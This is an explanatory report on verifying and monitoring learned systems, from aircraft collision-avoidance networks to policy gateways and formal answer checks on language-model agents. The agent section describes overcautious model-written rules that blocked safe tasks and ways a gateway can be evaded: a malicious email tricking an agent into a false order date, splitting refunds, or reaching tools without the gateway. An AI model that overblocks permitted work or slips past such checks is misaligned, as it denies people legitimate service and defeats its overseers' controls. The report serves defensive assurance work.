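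In a talk abstract, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer makes the stronger claim that runtime assurance guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviours in the system. This can be true only of the system as a whole, and only while the monitor and backup planner work correctly.

### What Marabou found

Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev published the Marabou analysis in 2023. Their network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and one output, which sets a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. The network cannot change the aircraft's speed.

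The verifier, Marabou, did not support tanh, the function that keeps the network's output between −1 and 1, so the researchers removed it and adjusted the properties to match. For example, "turn right at no more than 1.5 degrees per second" became "the value before tanh is at most 0.55". The adjusted properties are equivalent to the originals because tanh always increases with its input.

Another adaptation does limit the results. Some inputs are related by a sine function, which Marabou could not handle, so the researchers fixed the angle to the destination in each analysis. A proof for one angle does not cover the angles between it and the next one they tested.

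They also avoided a full closed-loop analysis and examined only the moment when the intruder is exactly at the minimum distance, which was 2,000 metres for this network. The property is that the network should not make the distance shrink if it has a choice. For an intruder on the right flying at the same speed, the distance shrinks when

turn over the next second > intruder's heading − own heading

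with angles to the right counted as positive. Suppose the intruder is directly to the right and its heading is 2 degrees further right, so the paths diverge. If the network turns 1 degree to the right, they still diverge. If it turns 2.5 degrees, they converge.

The network can turn the aircraft at most 3 degrees in a second, so its choice matters only when the two headings differ by less than that. The researchers limited the analysis to those situations, tested a range of intruder angles from 0 to 180 degrees, and found a violation at every one.

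These violations are not collisions. In the example with the 2.5-degree turn, two aircraft flying at 60 metres per second would approach each other at about half a metre per second. Even at 70 metres per second, the top speed in training, the worst choice would bring them together at about 7 metres per second, from 2,000 metres apart. The danger is that the network might keep making the same choice, and the analysis does not follow the aircraft long enough to show whether it would.

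The researchers also checked six specific encounters.

| Situation | Expected behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Intruder approaching head-on | Turn |
| Intruder overtaking from behind | Turn |
| Intruder alongside, flying the same way | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder alongside, flying the opposite way | Do not turn towards it |
| Intruder close and approaching from the right | Turn left |
| Intruder far away | Stay on course without a strong turn |

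The network did not behave as expected in five of the six cases. Cofer gives one example of a result that held: the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But when an approaching intruder is at the minimum distance, the network can fail to turn the aircraft away, which Cofer classes as unintended behaviour.

Finally, the researchers tested local robustness around five input points. At one of them, changing each input variable by up to 0.02 on its normalised scale could switch the advice from a strong left turn to a right turn. If 1 on that scale represents 180 degrees, this is a change of 3.6 degrees in the angles. Any network that advises left for some intruders and right for others has to switch somewhere. But if small sensor errors keep moving the inputs back and forth across that boundary, the aircraft could alternate between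 left and right turns and fail to avoid the intruder.

The researchers blame the training, which rarely produced situations at the minimum distance with nearly parallel headings. They suggest starting some training runs from the counterexamples. This is probably the most practical benefit of the analysis.

### Whether the analysed network is the one that flew

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev write that the network they analysed flew in a controlled experiment with two small aeroplanes. But Boeing's description of its planner does not match that network, even though Osipychev worked on both papers.

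| | Boeing's description | Marabou analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layers | Two, with 256 neurons each | Two, with 64 neurons each |
| Speed and heading inputs | Separate values for each aircraft | Differences between the aircraft |
| Minimum separation | 1,000 metres | 2,000 metres |
| Speeds in training | 50 to 100 m/s | 50 to 70 m/s |

The most likely explanation is that the project used more than one network. Liu and colleagues mention that it developed several and that they chose one that only steers. Their statement that this network flew is some evidence that it did, but the published descriptions don't establish which network was on board for which encounter. The 98 per cent success rate may therefore come from a different network than the one that broke the five expectations. A published hash of the file used on each flight would have shown which network flew.

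### The earlier taxiing demonstration

Collins had already demonstrated runtime assurance on a network that, like TaxiNet, finds the centre of a runway or taxiway in camera images. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's sideways position without the network. One uses GPS, one detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up acceleration measurements. The system continually selects the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence, then allows normal speed, slows the aircraft, or stops it.

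The option to slow down reduces unnecessary stops. At half the speed, braking takes about a quarter of the distance, so the aircraft can safely continue for longer while the network or the monitors improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and the system uses it to decide when to return to normal speed.

To provoke failures, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer does not report a run on a real aircraft.

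The formal proofs in this demonstration covered only the code around the network. The team used a formal specification to generate the software that selects a monitor and decides when to slow or stop, with a proof that the software meets the specification. These components are small and contain no learned parts, so they are much easier to verify than a network that processes images.

### Other flights and what they test

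Several other flight programmes come up in discussions of safe learned control, but most of them test something else.

| Flights | What or who was flying | What the flights test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A dogfights | Learned controllers | Close combat manoeuvres under the eye of safety pilots |
| XQ-58A, July 2023 | Learned controllers | Control of a large unmanned aircraft after a hazard analysis |
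| X-62A, September 2024 | A human pilot | A safety filter with a proof |
| NASA's unmanned aircraft | An autopilot without safety assurance | Independent monitors and emergency actions |
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Remote pilots | Alerts and guidance from a version of ACAS X |

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under experimental software. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that learned controllers flew the X-62A in simulated combat against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots on board could switch the software off but never had to during the dogfights.

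The laboratory describes a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks and does not mention a formal proof. It presents the flights as showing that such software can be used safely in aviation. But the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not repeatedly test one fixed system. Even if an unchanged controller had completed 21 independent flights without a disengagement, its failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

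The XQ-58A is a jet-powered drone in the largest US military size class. Bowers and Thomas (2024) report in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that controllers trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in July 2023. Before the flight, engineers used STPA, a method for working out which commands could be dangerous and in what circumstances. STPA can help engineers find the right properties to verify, but it does not prove that a network satisfies them.

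### A proof in the air, with a human pilot

The X-62A later flew with a formal safety filter called Guardrails. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the filter in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force to test whether the filter would stop them.

At every moment, Guardrails simulates what would happen if the aircraft began a safe backup manoeuvre, here a level turn of 180 degrees. It finds the smallest safety margin h along that path, then computes a weight

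λ = e^(−β × h)

where β is a positive constant, and λ is 1 whenever h is zero or less. The command sent to the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

For example, the pilot might command a roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second while the backup commands a roll away from it at 20. With λ at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at 10 degrees per second. With λ at 0.9, it rolls away at 14. Guardrails therefore takes over gradually, whereas the Munich monitor switches completely to its fallback.

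The proof shows that if the backup is safe at the start, it stays safe from then on. When the margin reaches zero, the aircraft follows the backup alone, and the backup never breaks a limit. The proof applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point with no wind and very simple actuators (the devices that carry out its commands).

Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden areas. It was less exact with g-force, the load the pilot feels, which had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In the model, the actual load approaches the commanded load without overshooting, so Guardrails restricted only the command. The real actuators are more complicated, and the measured load exceeded the limits by a fraction of a g in several tests.

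Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios and discuss these small violations elsewhere in the same article. The overshoots are a clear example of a correct proof giving a wrong prediction because the model was too simple. The researchers suggest a stricter limit on the command or a better actuator model.

The filter also had drawbacks. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. Near the lower limit, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary. A stronger response from the filter would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

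Guardrails could supervise a learned controller in the same way, but these flights did not test that. A learned controller may behave very differently from a pilot when the filter changes its commands. The X-62A has flown learned controllers with no reported proof, but it has not flown one with the filter, which does have a proof. A natural next step would be to fly the two together.

### Monitors without machine learning

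The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s shows that a monitor can take control from a pilot in routine service. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues note that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. High g-forces can knock a pilot unconscious, leaving nobody to respond to a warning.

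The system contains no machine learning, and avoiding terrain is easier than avoiding other aircraft because terrain does not move. Its service record is therefore good evidence for automatic takeover, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned controller would trigger the monitor too often.

NASA has extended the idea from fighters in the 1980s to small drones and general aviation, as Skoog describes in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*. According to NASA, work on small drones from 2015 to 2017 combined ground collision avoidance with virtual fences and forced landings. When an aircraft has several monitors, one might command a climb while another commands a landing. NASA's design adds rules for resolving such conflicts, including when to put people's lives ahead of saving the aircraft.

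Ancel (2024) describes more recent flight tests aimed at unmanned aircraft in cities. The safety software estimates risk during the flight and can start an emergency action by itself or through the pilot. It runs separately from the autopilot, so an autopilot fault is less likely to disable it as well.

Reliable Robotics flight-tested ACAS Xr, another member of the ACAS X family. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* lists an optionally crewed Cessna 208B Caravan, a ground radar, and an onboard processor running the software. The intruders were a crewed Cessna 182 and a small DJI drone. The main purpose was to collect data for technical standards.

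Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes the algorithm as validated for autonomous aircraft.

FLYING's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* reports that the system's behaviour and output changed between en route airspace and the busier airspace around airports, so good results in one setting may not carry over to the other. None of these accounts mentions a neural network in the avoidance software, so the flights are not evidence about learned collision avoidance.

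### What approval guidance asks for

DO-178C, the main standard for conventional airborne software, requires developers to test every requirement and check that the tests exercise the structure of the code. The structural check helps them find code that no requirement calls for. It doesn't work for a neural network, because a few tests can run every line of code without showing how the network will behave on other inputs.

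EASA's approach, learning assurance, extends the checks to the training data and training process. The guidance it released for comment in February 2023 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. One aim of the ForMuLA project was to propose formal methods as a way to meet some of EASA's objectives.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, AS6983. Cofer's May 2023 outline of the standard has four stages. Developers first define the operational design domain and train the model, then verify the trained model, then implement it in software, and then show that the implementation keeps the model's properties on the target hardware. The last stage is meant to deal with differences between the verified file and the running program.

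The outline uses some terms differently from verification researchers. "Stability" means that small changes around the training data do not cause large changes in the output, which is close to what those researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" in the outline refers to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. An applicant who offers a local robustness proof as evidence of "robustness" may therefore have proved something closer to "stability".

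Cofer suggests that developers of simple networks could rule out unintended behaviour with formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data. If a network has only two or three inputs, testing a fine grid may be easier than running a verifier, although the developer still has to justify the network's behaviour between the grid points.

Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of network. The first is a network whose failure would have only minor effects, which developers could treat as a black box and test against its requirements. The second is a small network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which developers could use where a failure could be catastrophic, but only with much stronger evidence. Cofer does not expect complex networks that process images to meet the stricter objectives yet.

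### Where approval stands

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) still cites EASA's guidance as a concept paper, which describes what the agency expects of applicants but is not a regulation. Applicants can rely on AS6983 only once it has been published and regulators have accepted it, and none of the accounts here shows that they have. An applicant in late 2026 should confirm both steps with the regulator before planning a safety case around the standard.

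No approved airborne function appears to rely on a proof about a neural network. Among the closest candidates, equipment built to the ACAS Xu standard seems to use tables rather than a neural network, the ForMuLA network is used on the ground to advise maintenance staff, and the Boeing planner flew only as an experiment. A small network with numerical inputs looks more likely to be approved than a vision system, but neither EASA's guidance nor Cofer's outline guarantees that a regulator would accept a verifier's result.

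Another route is runtime assurance, which puts monitors around a function that is too complex to verify. ASTM F3269-17 describes how to do this for unmanned aircraft. Cofer said in 2020 that the aim was to persuade the FAA that such monitors are sufficient, so that developers could update the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. But this helps only if the monitor and fallback are easier to verify than the network they protect, which Cofer lists as an open problem.

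## Formal checks on language models and agents in service

Companies now apply the idea behind runtime assurance to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A formal check can examine a chatbot's answer before a customer sees it, or an agent's action before it takes effect. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can send emails, run programs or issue refunds.)

Nobody proves general safety properties of a language model's weights. One reason is that language models have billions of parameters, far more than the networks in the verification competition. Even a much faster verifier would need an exact set of inputs and an exact condition on the outputs. Nobody knows how to write these for a property like "never help someone commit fraud", because the same letter can be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it and why.

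Engineers therefore control what the model can do. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends treating the model as untrusted. The model can affect the outside world only through tools that other software runs, and that software can first check each request against a set of rules. Engineers can then prove properties of the rules, for example that they never allow a refund after 30 days.

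### A refund rule, step by step

Suppose a shop's policy says that customers can return unused items for a refund within 30 days. An engineer or a language model first writes this in logic:

refund allowed if and only if (days since purchase ≤ 30) and (item is unused)

A customer asks about a kettle, and the chatbot replies, "You bought it 20 days ago, so you can have a refund." A second translation turns this answer into a premise (days since purchase = 20) and a conclusion (refund allowed). A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rule and the premise. It doesn't, because the customer may have used the kettle. The solver can produce that case as a counterexample, and the chatbot can add "if you haven't used it". If the customer had bought the kettle 40 days ago, the conclusion would contradict the rule.

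| Step | Possible error | Evidence that the step is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the policy in logic | The rule omits an exception for faulty goods | Human review and tests |
| Translate the answer | "Last month" becomes 20 days | Tests, and agreement between translations |
| Decide whether the conclusion follows | None, if the solver is sound | Proof |
| Establish the facts | The customer gives the wrong date | Order records |

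Only the third step has a proof. Researchers can test the translations, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the next translation is right. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two logical versions. A match is evidence of a faithful translation, but both versions could contain the same misreading.

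### What Amazon's 99 per cent means

AWS has sold a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't describe the test behind the figure in its title. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS was still advertising 99 per cent in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

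*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), a paper written almost entirely by AWS staff, describes how the service works and reports detailed results. An earlier version (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) appeared three months after the launch. Language models translate a policy document into rules, which people can correct. When an answer arrives, three language models translate it separately, and a solver compares the translations. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the conclusion follows from the rules.

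The solver is useful when several rules interact. In one example, a park offers discounts and prepaid credits, and a visitor asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough to get in. The chatbot answers no, and two language models from 2025 agreed because the ordinary price is $35.75. The solver found that buying credits lowers the total to $35.34, even though using them reduces the discount.

An and colleagues measured accuracy on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, running each pair three times for 1,689 decisions. In a third of the pairs, the answer was wrong. The table compares the service with language models acting as judges and with LINC, a research system that also translates text into logic.

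| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's check, three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge, three matching verdicts | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

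The paper reports "99.4% soundness" for the first row because 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A sound verifier would have made none. By the paper's definition, a check that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent. Amazon's check approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy, counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections, was 42 per cent.

An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. They also note that a rejected answer can be revised or passed to staff. Their choice is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, but someone who has just received an approved answer needs the last column of the table. On that measure, the check did only slightly better than the judge with extended reasoning, and the judge approved almost four times as many correct answers.

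The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 5 per cent of its answers were wrong and the check performed as it did in the test, about 0.6 per cent of approvals would be wrong instead of 5.6 per cent. But the researchers made most of the test's wrong answers mechanically, by removing conditions or reversing claims, and real mistakes may be harder to catch. The test set isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

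### An airline's refund policy

The rules in that test had no human corrections. An and colleagues measured the effect of correcting them on Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 test cases. With uncorrected rules, the check approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. After several hours of human work, it approved 20 of the 44 correct answers and no wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but only about a third of the test cases were held back from the people correcting the rules. Even if all 20 approvals had been for new, independent cases, the true share of wrong approvals could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

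The corrections show why it is hard to write a complete set of rules. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel if the flight operated, and later lists exceptions, including for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these passages into two contradictory rules, so the check flagged a correct answer about denied boarding as wrong. Another passage offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify. Someone at the airline has to decide what that passage means, because a solver can't.

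The service can also return the problems it finds to the chatbot, which then revises its answer. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent on policies from six businesses. But the service used the same check on the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many of the new approvals were correct.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. A "valid" result covers only what the rules have variables for. For example, a student's request for an extension based on a fake doctor's note could pass the check if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block a bad answer. In June 2026, AWS added tools for improving the rules. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement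 workflows* (2026) states that the results depend on how well customers define those rules.

### What customers have reported

HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a repost of an AWS article, gives results from three organisations.

| Customer | Use | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Logistics | Reviewing plans for vehicle charging points | About 8 hours per review reduced to minutes |
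| Lucid Motors | Financial forecasts | Weeks of work reduced to less than a minute |
| First Education & Technology Group | Checking a learning system's answers to students | Up to 80% less work to set up rules, and responses in 1.5 seconds instead of 8 to 13 |

These figures measure time and effort, but don't show how many wrong answers the checks caught or missed, or how many correct ones they rejected. The Lucid figure also covers a whole forecasting system, so the time saved can't be credited to the check. The first customer is part of Amazon. The three cases show that organisations find the service usable, but provide little evidence that it makes answers more accurate.

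### Checking an agent's actions

AWS also sells a check for agents, which became generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway blocks each request an agent makes to its tools unless a rule permits it. Engineers write the rules in Cedar, a language without loops that is simple enough for software to analyse mathematically. They can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write it in Cedar.

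The analysis can prove statements about every possible request. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for gold or platinum customers in which someone has written "and" instead of "or". No customer belongs to both tiers, so the analysis proves that the rule never allows a refund. It can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose a shop excludes limited-edition products from its bulk discount, then changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200. The new rule gives more discounts, for example on an order of 73, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

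People often miss what an access control rule permits. In a user study reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), a tool that describes exactly what a rule permits raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39 to 93 per cent. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also found that language models explain such rules fluently but can't reliably work out what the rules permit.

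The proofs don't establish that the facts in a request are true. AWS's example refund rule has a 90-day limit and reads the order date from the agent's request, which the language model fills in. If the model enters too recent a date, because it misread the real one or a malicious email tricked it, the gateway can approve a refund after the limit has passed. A shop can prevent this by taking the date from its order records. AWS's discount example similarly takes the customer's tier from a login token that the model can't change.

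A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. An agent that may refund anything below $500 could pay out $600 as two refunds of $300. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes newer rules that can keep a running total under a budget, but only within one session. No rule helps if the agent can reach a tool without going through the gateway.

Blocking an action is usually easier for a shop than for a car, because staff can review a blocked refund later, while a moving car needs a safe way to stop. But a shop still needs to know how often the gateway blocks legitimate requests, and AWS's product descriptions include no figures for this or for how often harmful requests get through.

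### AgentSpec's three test sets

Researchers have published more about such errors, but only from test sets. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, it must ask the user first. The conditions are ordinary Python functions with no proof of correctness, so AgentSpec enforces rules without proving they work as intended.

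The team tested rules written by people and rules written by o1, an OpenAI model that was among the strongest at the time.

| Agent | Test cases | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes and runs code | 750 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Stopped 87% of risky code |
| Does household tasks | 250 | Stopped all hazardous tasks | Stopped 96% of hazardous tasks, or possibly 71% |
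| Drives a car | 8 | Prevented all violations | Prevented 5 of 8 violations |

The paper reports that the handwritten rules caught more than 90 per cent of unsafe code, but they flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is only 79 per cent. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the expected flaw. Leaving those programs out gives 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one intervention in six was unnecessary.

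For household tasks, the paper reports that 95.56 per cent of hazardous tasks were stopped, and gives the same figure for precision, the share of interventions that were justified. It reports a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of hazards stopped, so this figure conflicts with the first, and o1's rules may have missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

Some of o1's rules were also too crude. One banned pouring, even to water a plant, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. The handwritten rules interfered less with safe tasks. The household agent completed 54 per cent of these tasks with the rules and 59 per cent without them. Checking a rule took only a few milliseconds. Eight driving scenarios are far too few to support a general claim about safe driving, even with a perfect score.

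### Agent benchmarks and real incidents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks. Only five let agents use real tools in an isolated container or work with live systems. Most of the others use simplified environments with a fixed set of tools. None has been validated against data on incidents in deployment, so nobody knows whether a better score means fewer incidents. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score.

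The reviewers ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones, was 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on a test of harmful requests but the safest on a test of malicious instructions hidden in data. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the safest on the first test and among the least safe on the second. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks test different risks, but a company can't assume that an agent that refuses harmful requests will also resist hidden instructions.

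High scores for guardrails warrant the same caution. Li and colleagues report that GuardAgent, which uses a second agent to enforce safety rules, was more than 98 per cent accurate on a test of access to healthcare records. That result is weak evidence of how well it would handle refunds.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 81 per cent of 210 AI safety benchmarks test only risks that their designers had already identified. They recommend multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the relevant requests occur in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests in a test about self-harm. Such requests made up 0.05 per cent of a sample of real conversations, which suggests about one failure per 100,000 requests overall. An operator could use its own records to make the same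 calculation for a refund agent.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The checks described so far cover single answers and actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose guarantees about what an AI system's actions do to the world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
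- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a system that controls batteries on a power grid, the world model might cover demand, equipment failures and electricity flow, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. The refund check has a rule and a solver but no world model, so it can't predict what happens after the shop pays the refund.

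Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the world model can't be made accurate enough for the threats that worry people most. Dickson argues that nobody can model the biology of an engineered virus in enough detail or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. The racing-car proof had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can use cautious limits for whatever is uncertain, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when reality differs from the model. Supporters also propose starting with narrow applications. These replies are convincing for systems such as power grids, where engineers already have good equations and years of measurements. They are much weaker for a general assistant that can talk to anyone about anything, because nobody can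 list everything its words might cause. Cautious limits would also trigger the fallback more often, as they did in the racing simulations.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. Its planned applications included energy networks and clinical trials. Anyone considering the approach for a real system should ask ARIA which of these projects have run outside a simulator, how often the world model's predictions were wrong, and whether the fallback took over in time.

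## Designing a field trial and deciding how much evidence is enough

The road and flight studies show that a monitor can work on a real vehicle, but none of them measured how often the monitor's assumptions fail in ordinary service. An operator who needs that rate has to run a trial.

Suppose a company wants to use a self-driving delivery van in a city at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). A learned controller plans the van's path, and a monitor like the Munich one checks each plan. A proof shows that the van won't hit anyone who obeys the traffic rules if a list of assumptions holds. The company could test this in seven steps.

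| Step | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Write down the property, the assumptions and the pass mark | Someone relaxes a limit after seeing the data |
| 2. Attach a measurement to each assumption | No instrument can show when an assumption is false |
| 3. Run in shadow mode, logging decisions that have no effect on the van | Breaches are common, or the monitor would have stopped the van constantly |
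| 4. Let the system drive under supervision | The fallback doesn't stop the van where the plan says it will |
| 5. Count breaches, interventions, missed hazards and unnecessary interventions | Reviewers can't tell whether an intervention was necessary |
| 6. Compare with the same van without the monitor | Dangerous events are just as frequent with the monitor on |
| 7. Repeat after each retraining | The company quotes the old version's record for the new one |

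### Fixing the claim in advance

The company should give its written plan to an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, before the trial starts. The GoMentum researchers decided after their track tests that some violations of the distance rule were not near-collisions. They were open about this, but a company with the same freedom could explain away inconvenient results.

The plan should also fix the number of hours. Suppose the system passes if it runs for 10,000 hours without a breach, and its true breach rate is high enough that it has only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the company could restart the count after every failed attempt, the system would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

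### Making assumptions observable

Each assumption needs a measurement and a threshold. For the van, the list might include these:

| Assumption | Measurement | Breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The van can brake at 5 m/s² | Brake tests every shift and whenever the weather changes | Braking is weaker than 5 m/s² |
| The brakes act within 0.3 seconds | Time from command to deceleration | The delay is longer |
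| The sensors detect every relevant road user | A separate set of sensors of a different type | The separate set finds someone the van missed |
| Pedestrians move at 2 m/s or less | Tracked speeds | A pedestrian moves faster |

The measuring instrument must not have the same fault it is meant to detect. For example, a log that relied on the racing car's LiDAR would have shown no problem near the reflective walls.

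For the learned parts, the company should also check whether the inputs resemble those used in development. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, calls this check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

Writing the list may show that the proof relies on unrealistic assumptions. A jogger would exceed the 2 m/s limit, so the company might have to raise the limit and redo the proof, and the higher limit would cause more interventions.

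### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a person drives while the learned controller and the monitor receive live sensor data and log what they would do. This is an easy way to measure how often the assumptions fail, because who is driving has little effect on how fast a jogger runs or whether the system misses a cyclist. But a careful driver may never brake hard, so the team has to schedule brake tests.

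Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that such a log should record the software version, the synchronised inputs, the driving conditions and the monitor's output ("allow" or "intervene") for every decision. Reviewers then decide which output was correct, using a rule that the team set in advance and that doesn't depend on the monitor's calculations. "Intervene" is correct only if continuing with the plan would have broken the safety condition.

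Reviewers can make some of these judgements using only the rest of the recording. If the monitor predicted where a cyclist could go, they can check where the cyclist went. But shadow mode can't directly show whether the learned controller's plan would have caused a crash, because the van never carried it out. Reviewers have to simulate the plan, including how other people might have reacted to it.

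### Supervised operation and what to count

Under supervision, the learned controller drives, the monitor can intervene, and a safety driver can overrule both. Each of the monitor's decisions falls into one of four groups.

| | Continuing would have been safe | Continuing would have been unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor allowed the plan | Correct | Missed hazard |
| Monitor intervened | Unnecessary intervention | Correct |

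When the monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next, so if the van brakes and nobody gets hurt, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Reviewers again have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the result depends on the simulation model. The company should therefore report doubtful cases, like the 18 in the Munich replay, separately.

When the safety driver takes over, we can't observe what the monitor would have done a moment later, so each takeover needs its own entry in the log. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety claims on a falling trend in takeovers. Takeovers may also become less frequent because drivers have learned to trust the van, even if it is no safer.

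Evaluators should group logged decisions into encounters before calculating a failure rate, because a count of individual decisions can overstate the evidence. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method with 50,000 decisions, a number that a monitor making ten decisions a second reaches in less than an hour and a half.

### Comparing with the same van without the monitor

A good safety record doesn't show that the monitor made the system safer. In the covered hallway, racing-car controllers with a proof did no better than those without one. In simulated races, Musau and colleagues' monitor made one controller crash more often.

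Each day, the company could randomly choose which vans drive with the monitor active and which have it in shadow mode, with a safety driver in every van. Collisions will probably be too rare to compare, so the team needs to compare a more frequent event, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. The reviewers who judge these events shouldn't know whether the monitor was active.

If the monitor halves the rate of such events, the trial needs roughly 47 of them without the monitor and 24 with it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At one event per 100 hours without the monitor, that takes about 4,700 hours in each condition. The comparison should also count the side effects of unnecessary stops, such as close calls from behind.

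### The rule of three

Suppose the van has a chance p of causing harm in any given hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without harm is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−p × n)

If harm occurs at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours falls to 5 per cent when p × n is about 3. So if n hours pass without harm, a company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. To show that harm occurs no more than once in a million hours, it needs 3 million hours without harm. One van driving day and night would take 342 years, and a hundred vans would take almost three and a half.

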